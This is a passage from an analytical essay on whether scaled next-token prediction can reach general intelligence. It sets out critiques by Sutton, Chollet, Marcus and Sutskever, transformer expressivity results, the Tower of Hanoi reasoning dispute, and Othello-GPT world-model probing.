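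This is why agents can now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Under LeCun's formula, that would be nearly impossible at any plausible error rate. His argument still has some force when nothing exposes a mistake. For example, if a model invents a date in a biography, no test will fail, and the model may write the next ten paragraphs to agree with it.

### Sutton and Silver: learning from consequences

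Sutton sees intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he thinks a system learns by acting and seeing what happens, so one that only watched videos would not satisfy him. In September 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen.

Sutton and Silver called the alternative the "era of experience" in a 2025 paper. In it, an agent goes through a continuing stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and its knowledge consists of predictions about that stream. For example, a delivery robot might predict that crossing a corridor will take 30 seconds, find that it takes 50, and change both its estimate and its route. Sutton thinks that imitating text offers no such check, because the model has no goal in the world that would make one reply right and another wrong.

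Patel answered that the next token is the check, because the model predicts it and learns from its mistake. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds to it. He is only partly right about pretraining. Chat logs include replies and laboratory notebooks record how experiments turned out, so a base model has to predict some consequences. But these are consequences of other people's actions, and the model never chooses an action itself to see what happens.

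Reinforcement learning after pretraining fills part of this gap. Patel mentioned models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton considered mathematics a special case, because the consequences of a step follow from known rules, while those of an action in the physical world have to be learned. Programming lies between the two. When a model runs a program that crashes, it has observed a real consequence of its action, and developers can collect enormous numbers of such results.

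They also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton said that infants don't learn by imitation, since nobody can show a baby which muscles to move. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to basic trial and error. He thought that someone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. So far, AI has developed in almost the opposite order. Systems that can't move like a squirrel can write software and prove theorems, so learning from human records can achieve more than Sutton's view implies.

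Sutton's more recent remarks are milder. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview about his new company, he called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and estimated that skilful language use makes up 20% or a quarter of intelligence. He considered the models a success for *The Bitter Lesson* because they used vast computation, but said its warning also applies to them because the supply of human text limits them. His main complaint was that their weights never change while people use them.

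His co-founder Khurram Javed said that any amount of pretraining is fine as long as the model can keep learning afterwards. But Javed doesn't think developers can add this ability to an existing model. He thinks they would have to train a new one from scratch with methods that also learn how to learn, and by that standard the recipe needs a new foundation. In a comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, one reader argued the opposite, that the whole system can keep learning even if the language model inside it stays fixed.

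Sutton and Javed also reject synthetic data (training data generated by software) because of what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, partly because it contains many other agents. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes. Someone would first have to understand the problem well enough to produce the right training data, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that new self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed answered that teams of engineers keep correcting those simulators against the real world, and that an agent should be able to make those corrections itself.

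The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports Sutton's strongest recent claim, made in June, that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and therefore can't make real discoveries. This is false in mathematics, where AI systems have found proofs that experts had sought for decades. Proof checkers can evaluate the outputs there, so the claim may hold up better in fields where the only test is a slow experiment.

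### Chollet: searching for programs

Chollet judges a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills. He thinks that solving a new kind of problem means putting together a new program for it, and that adjusting weights to fit millions of examples is a poor way to do that.

Suppose a puzzle turns the list 3, 1, 4 into 1, 3, and the list 5, 9, 2, 6 into 2, 9, 5. A program that drops the last number and reverses the rest fits both examples. It will also work on a list of a thousand numbers, whether or not anyone has seen a list that long before. A search can find such a program by trying combinations of simple operations, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 operations to choose from, there are about 10 trillion programs of ten steps. A neural network that narrowed each step to two likely operations would leave only 1,024. Chollet therefore wants to use a neural network to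 guide the search for a program. In 2025 he co-founded the company Ndea to build such systems.

In 2024 Chollet called language models an off-ramp on the road to general intelligence, and at the time they did poorly on his ARC-AGI puzzles. When OpenAI's o3 made the first big jump in December 2024, he acknowledged a breakthrough and suggested that o3 was searching through chains of thought, each of which works like a program written in ordinary language. GPT-6 Astra has since achieved a near-perfect score on the latest version of the puzzles.

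If Chollet is right about o3, his prediction about language models was wrong, but his view that search is needed may be correct. A reasoning model tries several approaches, drops the ones that fail, and can write and run code. Developers got this behaviour by training pretrained transformers with rewards. Chollet's supporters can call that a new foundation, and the recipe's supporters can call it post-training. They disagree about what to call the method, which can't be resolved with test scores.

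### Marcus: symbols and facts

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised neural networks since the 1990s for failing to learn rules that apply to any input. In one of his early examples, a network was trained to repeat binary numbers. The training examples were all even, such as 0110 and 1010, so they all ended in 0. A person given 1111 answers 1111, but the network answered 1110, because it had learned about each digit separately and had only ever seen 0 as the last one. A symbolic program doesn't make this mistake, because "copy x" works for any x.

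Marcus argues that a language model has no separate store of facts to consult and correct, so it produces a false statement about someone's life in the same way as a true one. He wants hybrid systems that combine networks with symbolic rules and databases.

Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* was wrong as a forecast for the field. Networks went on to make large gains in the reasoning tasks where he expected little progress, though they still state falsehoods with confidence. In 2025 Marcus argued that much of the later success supports his view, because models such as o3 rely on running code, which is a symbolic tool. He is partly right, since a calculator or a database is more reliable than a network's memory. But nobody has hand-coded the rules of chess or grammar into these systems. The network writes whatever program it needs, which fits Sutton's preference for general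 methods at least as well as it fits Marcus's hybrids.

### Sutskever: models that generalise badly

Of these critics, Sutskever objects least to neural networks. In *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, Patel suggested that one kind of training signal might be too hard to learn, and Sutskever replied that there is nothing deep learning can't do. But he objects that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He dates the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He said that text for pretraining is finite, and that computers are now large enough that new ideas are scarcer than computing power.

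He began by asking why models did very well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, and when told about that, bring back the first. He suspected that developers, without quite meaning to, design reinforcement learning tasks to resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. If models also generalise poorly, they will do better on the tests than in real work.

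Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique, and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more.

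Evolution could explain some of the human advantage. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but starts with excellent vision that evolved over millions of years. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, so Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning. Part of it may be a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Sutskever expects value functions to make reinforcement learning faster, but said that anything they can do is also possible without them, more slowly. He has ideas about the deeper principle behind human learning but would not discuss them.

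Even if Sutskever is right about learning, the recipe could still succeed. A system that needs a thousand times as much practice as a person can reach the same skill if a developer can supply the practice, as is possible in software and mathematics. His argument is stronger for work that offers few examples, such as running one particular company or studying a rare disease. It is also stronger if developers are aiming for the target he now describes, something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job, because no amount of stored knowledge would meet that description. Agents can handle much longer tasks than they could in November 2025, so his two-bug example is more out of date than the rest of his case.

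### How many researchers share the doubts

AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field, published that March. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies, as van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

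The survey records what researchers believed before most of the progress in agents, and they might answer differently now. The question also covered all current approaches, so the answers don't show whether the doubters agreed with LeCun, Sutton or anyone else. A respondent could answer "unlikely" and still expect the missing pieces to arrive within a few years, much as Hassabis does.

### What the alternatives had built by late 2026

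Investors have funded several of the critics' attempts to prove their case. LeCun's company, AMI, was less than three months old when it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeCun says its video models can already detect physically impossible events on screen. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from his circle contain a proof supporting JEPA's training target, but also findings that current models are still brittle. In September, AMI vice president Michael Rabbat described the company as in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story.

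Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had raised $3 billion by the time of his interview and $7 billion by August 2026, when *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that the company might soon present its first product. A month earlier, Nvidia had bought a stake in SSI, and SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Although Sutskever criticizes scaling, he had said that the very best system would still need a lot of computation. He denied that a researcher needs the largest computers to show that an idea works.

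Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, departs furthest from pretraining on internet text. Huang and Lin, writing as investors, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company's agent will have no pretraining or human examples to imitate, and will discover everything through its own experience in a world built to teach it. This plan is much riskier than Javed's approach, which accepts pretraining, because the agent would have to rediscover language and science.

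Oak Lab, Sutton and Javed's company in Toronto, is starting with a handful of people. Its plans build on the design in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), in which an agent learns a model of its world, plans with it, and keeps forming new abstractions. In the long term, Sutton and Javed want to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current hardware.

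Defenders of the recipe point out that none of these companies has shown a system that comes close to the leading language models in mathematics, programming or conversation. Javed answers that a new approach has to get worse before it gets better, and that large laboratories can't accept this because they have products to sell. That may explain why OpenAI hasn't switched, but it can't explain why small companies with no products haven't produced comparable results.

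Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning famous, ran on two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Both showed a clear advantage on an existing task at a modest scale. Patel replied that the field fully accepted the transformer only after it had kept working at larger scales. Still, if JEPA or continual learning is a better foundation, a small system should be able to show it in a fair comparison, for instance by learning an unfamiliar job from much less experience than a transformer needs. SSI and AMI keep much of their work secret, so the absence of such a result is weaker evidence against them than if they published everything.

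## What a transformer can compute, and what it learns to compute

Some setting of the weights in Marcus's early network would have copied 1111 correctly, but training hadn't found it. Claims about what transformers can't do may concern any of three properties:

- Expressivity: whether any setting of the weights performs the task.
- Learnability: whether training finds such a setting.
- Length generalisation: whether the solution that training finds still works on inputs longer than the training examples.

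Training can't teach a transformer a task that no setting of its weights can do. Even if some setting works, training may miss it, or may find one that works only at the input lengths in the training data.

### One pass through a fixed number of layers

A transformer passes every input through the same number of layers, whether the input has ten tokens or a million. Each layer processes all positions at once. A longer input therefore gets more parallel computation but no more sequential steps, which is a problem for tasks where each step needs the result of the one before.

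Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row, and a network has to work out their final order from a long list of swaps, such as "swap positions 2 and 5". A person would make the swaps one at a time, but a network that has to answer in one pass can't do that if there are more swaps than layers. It could merge them instead. The first round works out the combined effect of the first and second swaps, of the third and fourth, and so on, all at the same time. The next round merges those results in pairs. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. Since the network has a fixed number of layers, a long enough list would still need too many rounds.

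A proof that transformers can't do this must also rule out every cleverer shortcut. To find such proofs, researchers compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates without loops. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. The relevant circuits have NOT, AND and OR gates, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if such circuits can solve it at every input length without getting deeper, and with the number of gates growing at most polynomially, for example with the square or cube of the input length. Multiplying two numbers and counting the 1s in a string are both in TC⁰.

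If a transformer's numbers have only moderate precision, every problem it can solve in one pass is in TC⁰. The proof replaces each operation in each layer with a small circuit. Attention takes weighted averages, which majority gates can compute at a fixed depth. Because the number of layers is also fixed, the whole circuit has a fixed depth.

The cup problem is probably outside TC⁰. David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking the order of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class whose circuits can deepen with the logarithm of the input length, as the rounds of merging do. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as most theorists expect, then no transformer can track the cups in one pass for inputs of every length. But nobody has proved this difference, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time.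 *Let Me Think!* (2025) relies on a similar assumption to argue that one pass is probably not enough to tell whether two points in a network are connected.

Even under that assumption, the theorem implies only that some list is too long for a particular model, and it doesn't give the length at which that model fails. A model with 100 layers might be able to carry out the 20 rounds that a million swaps require.

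### Writing the steps down

A model that may write before it answers can handle the cups as a person would:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Positions 1 and 3 | C E B D A |

The model writes one row for each swap. Each row depends only on the row above it and the next swap, so it takes the same small amount of work however long the list is. Every token the model writes becomes part of its input, and the model makes another full pass through its layers to produce the next one. The chain of thought provides the sequential steps that the layers lack, and it also serves as memory.

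Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds:

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little working memory |
| About n | The cups, and anything else that involves tracking a fixed number of possible states |
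| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

They could not identify any concrete reasoning problem on which log n steps would help. The last row follows from a pair of bounds:

$$\text{TIME}(t) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\text{TIME}}(t^2+n^2)$$

CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t written steps. TIME(t) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard simplified model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. The tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. With t = n³, for example, transformers can solve every problem that a Turing machine can solve in about n³ steps, and none that requires much more than n⁶. If t can be any polynomial, transformers can solve exactly the polynomial-time problems.

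The left-hand bound comes from constructing a transformer that simulates a Turing machine. The machine has a tape of symbols and a head that, at each step, reads one cell, writes to it and moves left or right. Each token of the chain of thought records one step. To read the current cell, the transformer uses attention to add up the earlier moves, which gives the head's position, and then to find the last time the head was there and retrieve the symbol it wrote.

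These results depend on how precisely the network stores its numbers. Researchers usually assume that the number of bits grows with log n, which is just enough to represent a position in the input; a million positions need about 20 bits. If the number of bits stays fixed as inputs grow, a one-pass transformer is limited to AC⁰, a weaker class whose circuits have no majority gates and can't determine, for strings of every length, whether most of the bits are 1. Unlimited precision would add a lot of computational power, but no real computer has it.

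The Turing-machine construction also slightly modifies how the vectors are normalised and uses an idealised form of attention that splits its weight equally among the best-matching positions. The upper bounds hold without these changes. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine if the number of written steps is unlimited.

So the fixed number of layers is a weak argument against the recipe, because a next-token predictor can write out intermediate steps, though it is a better reason not to expect correct immediate answers to long calculations. But the constructions use weights chosen by mathematicians, and they don't show that pretraining or later training by reward produces anything similar. Merrill and Sabharwal also caution that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

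### Testing the theories against trained networks

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested seven theories of what transformers can do against what they actually do. They worked out what each theory implies for up to 19 tasks, proving new results where nobody had done the analysis. The tasks included deciding whether most bits in a string are 1 (majority), deciding whether the number of 1s is odd (parity), adding binary numbers, matching brackets, looking up an item by its position, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph.

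They ran three experiments, published in October 2026:

1. They trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on each task, with inputs of size 8 to 256 and up to 65,536 examples.
2. They trained networks on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, trying three network sizes and nine ways of encoding word order.
3. They gave most of the tasks, at sizes up to 128, to five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning turned off.

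A task counted as easy if the best network or model scored at least 90% at the largest size. Scores on most tasks were corrected for guessing. The table shows how often each theory's predictions matched the results.

| Theory | What it treats as easy | Small transformers | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Tasks a program can do by counting earlier tokens | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
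| Star-free | Patterns in the order of tokens, without counting | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | Tasks for fixed-depth circuits without majority gates | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | Tasks in which little information has to pass from the start of the input to the end | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | Tasks for fixed-depth circuits with majority gates | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
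| MPC | Tasks that many computers can do in a few rounds of messages | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | Yes-or-no tasks whose answer seldom changes when one bit flips | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

C-RASP did best, but it wrongly implied that small transformers would fail at simple lookups, because its programs can't look things up by content. On language models, every theory did worse than predicting "hard" every time, which would have been right on 15 of the 17 tasks because only 2 were easy. The same strategy would have scored 11 of 19 on the small transformers.

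TC⁰ scored badly because it limits what a transformer can compute, and a task within that limit may still be very hard to learn. Of the 19 tasks, 17 counted as easy under TC⁰. Every network and language model failed the other two, the path-finding tasks, in all three experiments.

Parity shows most clearly how a task can be possible but hard to learn. Suitable weights exist in theory, but the small transformers failed even on strings of 8 bits. There are only 256 such strings, yet after training on 65,536 examples the networks got only 50% to 59% of their training examples right. The sensitivity theory offers a plausible explanation. Because flipping any single bit changes the answer, the weights that work are isolated, and there is little to guide training towards them.

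In another task, the network had to determine whether a list of links contained a particular link. It failed when the training data labelled only the final answer. When Altabaa and colleagues put the question first and labelled every link as a match or not, the same small network learned the task at five of the six sizes, so its architecture was already adequate.

Success at longer lengths depended heavily on how the network encoded position, and no encoding was best for every task. On the majority task, networks trained on up to 32 bits still worked on 256. On the task with one type of bracket nested to any depth, only one of the 27 combinations of network size and encoding did this, and only in one of its five training runs. Knowing from theory that some transformer solves a task at all lengths doesn't help in choosing an encoding.

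The only task the language models reliably solved was checking whether a list contained a certain item. They failed at majority on long strings, but a small transformer can learn majority from scratch, so attention alone can't explain their failure. Tokenisation and training data may matter too. With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128, which is consistent with the theorems about written steps. It still failed at brackets, binary addition and one lookup task. The bracket task required an unusual answer format, and GPT-5 ran out of tokens on between 3% and 25% of its addition answers, depending on the format. The test didn't include the five-cup problem, and all five language models are now well behind the best.

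### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

The dispute over long calculations predates reasoning models. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) presented evidence that transformers match fragments of calculations they have seen instead of working through the steps. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (Dubach, 2026) cites the earlier paper's finding that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right.

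Multiplication is awkward for a model that answers immediately, because it has to write the first digit first. For example, 347 × 286 is 99,242, but 347 × 289 is 100,283. Changing the last digit of one factor changes the first digit of the answer, so the model must work out all the carries before it writes anything. The multiplication result is a measurement of models from 2023, though Dubach counts it among "theorems" that prove a ceiling for transformers. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so no known theorem rules out a transformer doing it in one pass. A current model can also write out the partial products or run a calculator.

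In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a similar case against models trained to reason. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the others back on top. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

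The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, it began to drop sharply at seven or eight discs. Near that point the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm barely helped, even though they then only had to carry it out.

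*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote, replied to *The Illusion of Thinking* within days. At about 10 tokens per move, the 32,767 moves for the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi take roughly 328,000 tokens, five times the 64,000 that the models could write. *The Illusion of Thinking* had also marked models wrong for not solving river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, which have no solution. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

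Both papers needed corrections. Lawsen had assumed that the models must repeat the whole list of moves at every step. Without that assumption, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 discs, well beyond the point where most of the models failed. In the corrected comment, Lawsen suggests that the models stopped before they had to, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and everything above 12 discs. They replied that on eight discs the first illegal move came at around move 40 of 255, which is an error rather than an early stop. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with Claude and DeepSeek models and found no cut-off answers. Output limits therefore explain the failures at 15 discs but not at eight.

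*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a better explanation. Models had to give the first part of the ten-disc solution, with the labels on the discs shuffled so that the models couldn't recite a memorised answer. Accuracy again collapsed as the number of moves grew, but the curve matched what an accumulation of small random errors would produce. The table shows why this would look like a sudden failure if a model got each move right 99.73% of the time and never recovered from a mistake.

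| Discs | Moves | Tokens, at 10 per move | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | under 0.01% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

The model is the same with 7 discs as with 12. LeCun applied the same arithmetic to long answers, but it suits the Tower of Hanoi better than ordinary text because every move must be correct and the test gives no feedback.

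Small random errors don't explain all the failures, however. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. It solved the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, with near-perfect accuracy, yet failed a solvable river crossing that takes 11. The Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for every move, whereas the river crossing requires trying out combinations. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large river-crossing puzzles are also rarer on the web.

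Later models still lose accuracy on larger puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, once a puzzle passed a certain size. They take an abrupt collapse as a sign of brittle pattern-matching and expect real reasoning to decline gradually. But their formula for the Tower of Hanoi with n disks multiplies together 2ⁿ − 1 moves with the same chance of success on each, so it produces an abrupt collapse in any solver that makes occasional mistakes, including a careful person.

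The collapse can disappear when software around the model catches its mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that calls the model several times for each move and chooses the answer by vote. It completed the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Apple's researchers would object that such aids conceal weak reasoning, which is why they excluded tools. Excluding them is a fair way to study an unaided model, but it doesn't show what a system built on such a model can achieve.

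### Loops, recurrent layers and hybrids

Developers can also change the transformer to take more steps before it writes anything. A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times, and the number of loops can grow with the input. To track the cups through a thousand swaps, it could use about 10 rounds of merging, each taking one or more loops, instead of a thousand written rows. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a depth growing with log n is enough for some setting of the weights to do this kind of tracking and to find out whether two points in a network are connected.

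Older recurrent networks can solve this more directly. They update a fixed-size memory at every token, so a network could store the current order of the cups and change it at every swap. But they train slowly because they have to process tokens one at a time, which transformers don't have to do in training.

State-space models, such as Mamba, also carry a fixed-size memory forward, but they restrict how it can change. In simplified form, the update is

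$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

where h is the memory, x is the incoming token's vector, and A and B control how much the model keeps and adds. Since each step only multiplies and adds, a computer can combine many steps in parallel, much like merging swaps. That makes training fast but gives up some of the power of a true recurrent network. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal showed that the common versions stay within TC⁰, like a one-pass transformer. They would therefore have the same trouble with the cups, despite having a memory that seems designed for the job.

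If a text lists more phone numbers than a fixed-size memory can hold, the model also has to lose some of them before the user asks for one. A model with attention can look back at the list. An external memory helps models with a fixed-size memory, and it can also improve length generalisation. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba and recurrent models to use a memory tool on graph problems with up to 10 nodes, and they then solved problems with 1,000. They generalised much less far on the Tower of Hanoi, where the length of the answer grows exponentially.

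Hybrids combine both kinds of layer, mostly to reduce the computation that attention needs on long inputs. Dubach gives the example of AI21's Jamba, which has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has one full attention layer for every three layers of a recurrent form of attention that needs less computation.

These models depart from the recipe if it requires an unmodified transformer. But most of the case for the recipe rests on predicting broad text at scale, and a hybrid can keep the same data, next-token loss and post-training. Pachocki doesn't mention attention in his argument about compression. Replacing some layers with layers that need less compute changes part of the recipe but keeps its main idea. Diffusion language models, which produce text by repeatedly filling in or correcting many positions at once, depart further because they replace left-to-right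 prediction, though they also learn from broad text.

A looped or recurrent network would be stronger evidence against the transformer if it learned something that an ordinary transformer could not learn from the same data, even if the transformer were larger and could write out unlimited steps. A fair comparison would give both networks the same total computation, because each extra loop runs the same layers again.

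## Whether predicting text teaches rules or surface patterns

A network might predict text well by matching surface patterns. This is an objection to the argument from the detective novel, in which good prediction requires a model of whatever produced the text. Someone who has memorised a thousand sums gives the same answers as someone who can add, until they meet a sum they haven't memorised. It is hard to tell whether a network trained on internet text has learned rules or surface patterns, because nobody knows everything in that text. Researchers therefore often train a small network on a world whose rules they know completely, such as a board game or a street map, and then examine what it has learned.

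### A board inside a move predictor

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours of the discs, which a list of moves doesn't record.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and nothing in the data indicated that there was a board or that C4 is next to C5. On new games, the network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when they removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four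 possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games.

The researchers then checked whether the network's internal vectors encoded the state of the board. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a fact off those vectors. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

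A network may contain information that it doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's internal representation of the board. They changed the internal vectors until the probe's output changed for one square, ran the rest of the network, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. It made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edits had no effect. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, which could not have appeared in the training data.

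Simpler linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, got more than 20% of the squares wrong. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network records each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move, and a linear probe can read those labels accurately. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and a linear probe can't compute this exclusive-or relation.

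The training data made a large difference. Li and colleagues also trained a network on championship games, and its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, then replaced some of both networks' moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games went on playing almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Champions avoid most legal moves, so their games reveal less about the rules. But the championship network also had less than a hundredth as many games to learn from, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

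Even the better network may reach a correct board by a messy method. According to a 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong, Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that each cover some situations.

### Recovering a missing rule

Othello-GPT was trained on games that used every rule of Othello. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tests whether a transformer can work out part of a rule that its training data never shows directly. Some critics hold that networks can only interpolate, meaning they treat a new case like the most similar cases in their training data. Gray chose a rule for which interpolation gives the wrong answer.

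The network watches a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1. At each time step, a cell becomes 1 if there is an odd number of 1s among the cell and its two neighbours, and 0 otherwise. This is a three-way exclusive or. Suppose training never shows the result for the pattern 111, which is 1:

| Patterns in training | Result | Cells that differ from 111 |
|---|---|---|
| 110, 101, 011 | 0 | 1 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 1 | 2 |
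| 000 | 0 | 3 |

Changing any one cell changes the result, so the three patterns most similar to 111 all give 0. A majority vote of all seven patterns also gives 0. Gray proved that nearest-neighbour voting, several standard statistical methods and random forests all get the missing case wrong.

Training provided only indirect evidence of the missing result. The transformer predicted four time steps in a row, using the probabilities it predicted for each step as the input to the next. Gray never scored its predictions for cells in the missing pattern, but did score its predictions for nearby cells one step later, which a wrong value would spoil. Two steps are enough to determine the missing result with certainty.

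After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had produced the missing result. Gray then trained networks for 220 passes on the patterns that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Gray fitted a formula to the calculation in two networks with perfect scores and confirmed that both computed an exclusive or.

Success depended heavily on the training method. On a related rule, all ten runs succeeded with this method, but only one did when Gray rounded the predictions to 0 or 1 between steps, and none did when the network predicted only a single step. During pretraining, language models normally receive the true previous tokens rather than their own predicted probabilities.

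Gray's second test is closer to ordinary pretraining. A small transformer was given numbers produced by two operations in a row and had to identify the operations, then apply them to another number. Training included 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations, leaving one for testing. On the four left-out pairs that Gray studied in detail, average accuracy ranged from 28% to 73%, while the best interpolation method reached 18%. However, training had already included each operation in other pairs, so the network had to combine known rules, not discover a new one.

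Gray acknowledges that the networks had two layers, the tasks were synthetic, and not every run succeeded. Computing the exclusive or of three cells is also much easier than the eight-bit parity task that small transformers failed in the tests of computational theories. The experiment refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate, but it doesn't estimate how often a language model does something other than interpolate.

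### Good directions from a bad map

The study by Vafa and colleagues that forced the Othello networks off course also contains the best-known evidence on the other side. It starts from a weakness in tests that count legal moves. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a program that picked columns at random would almost always make a legal move, because players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. It would do so without keeping any record of the board.

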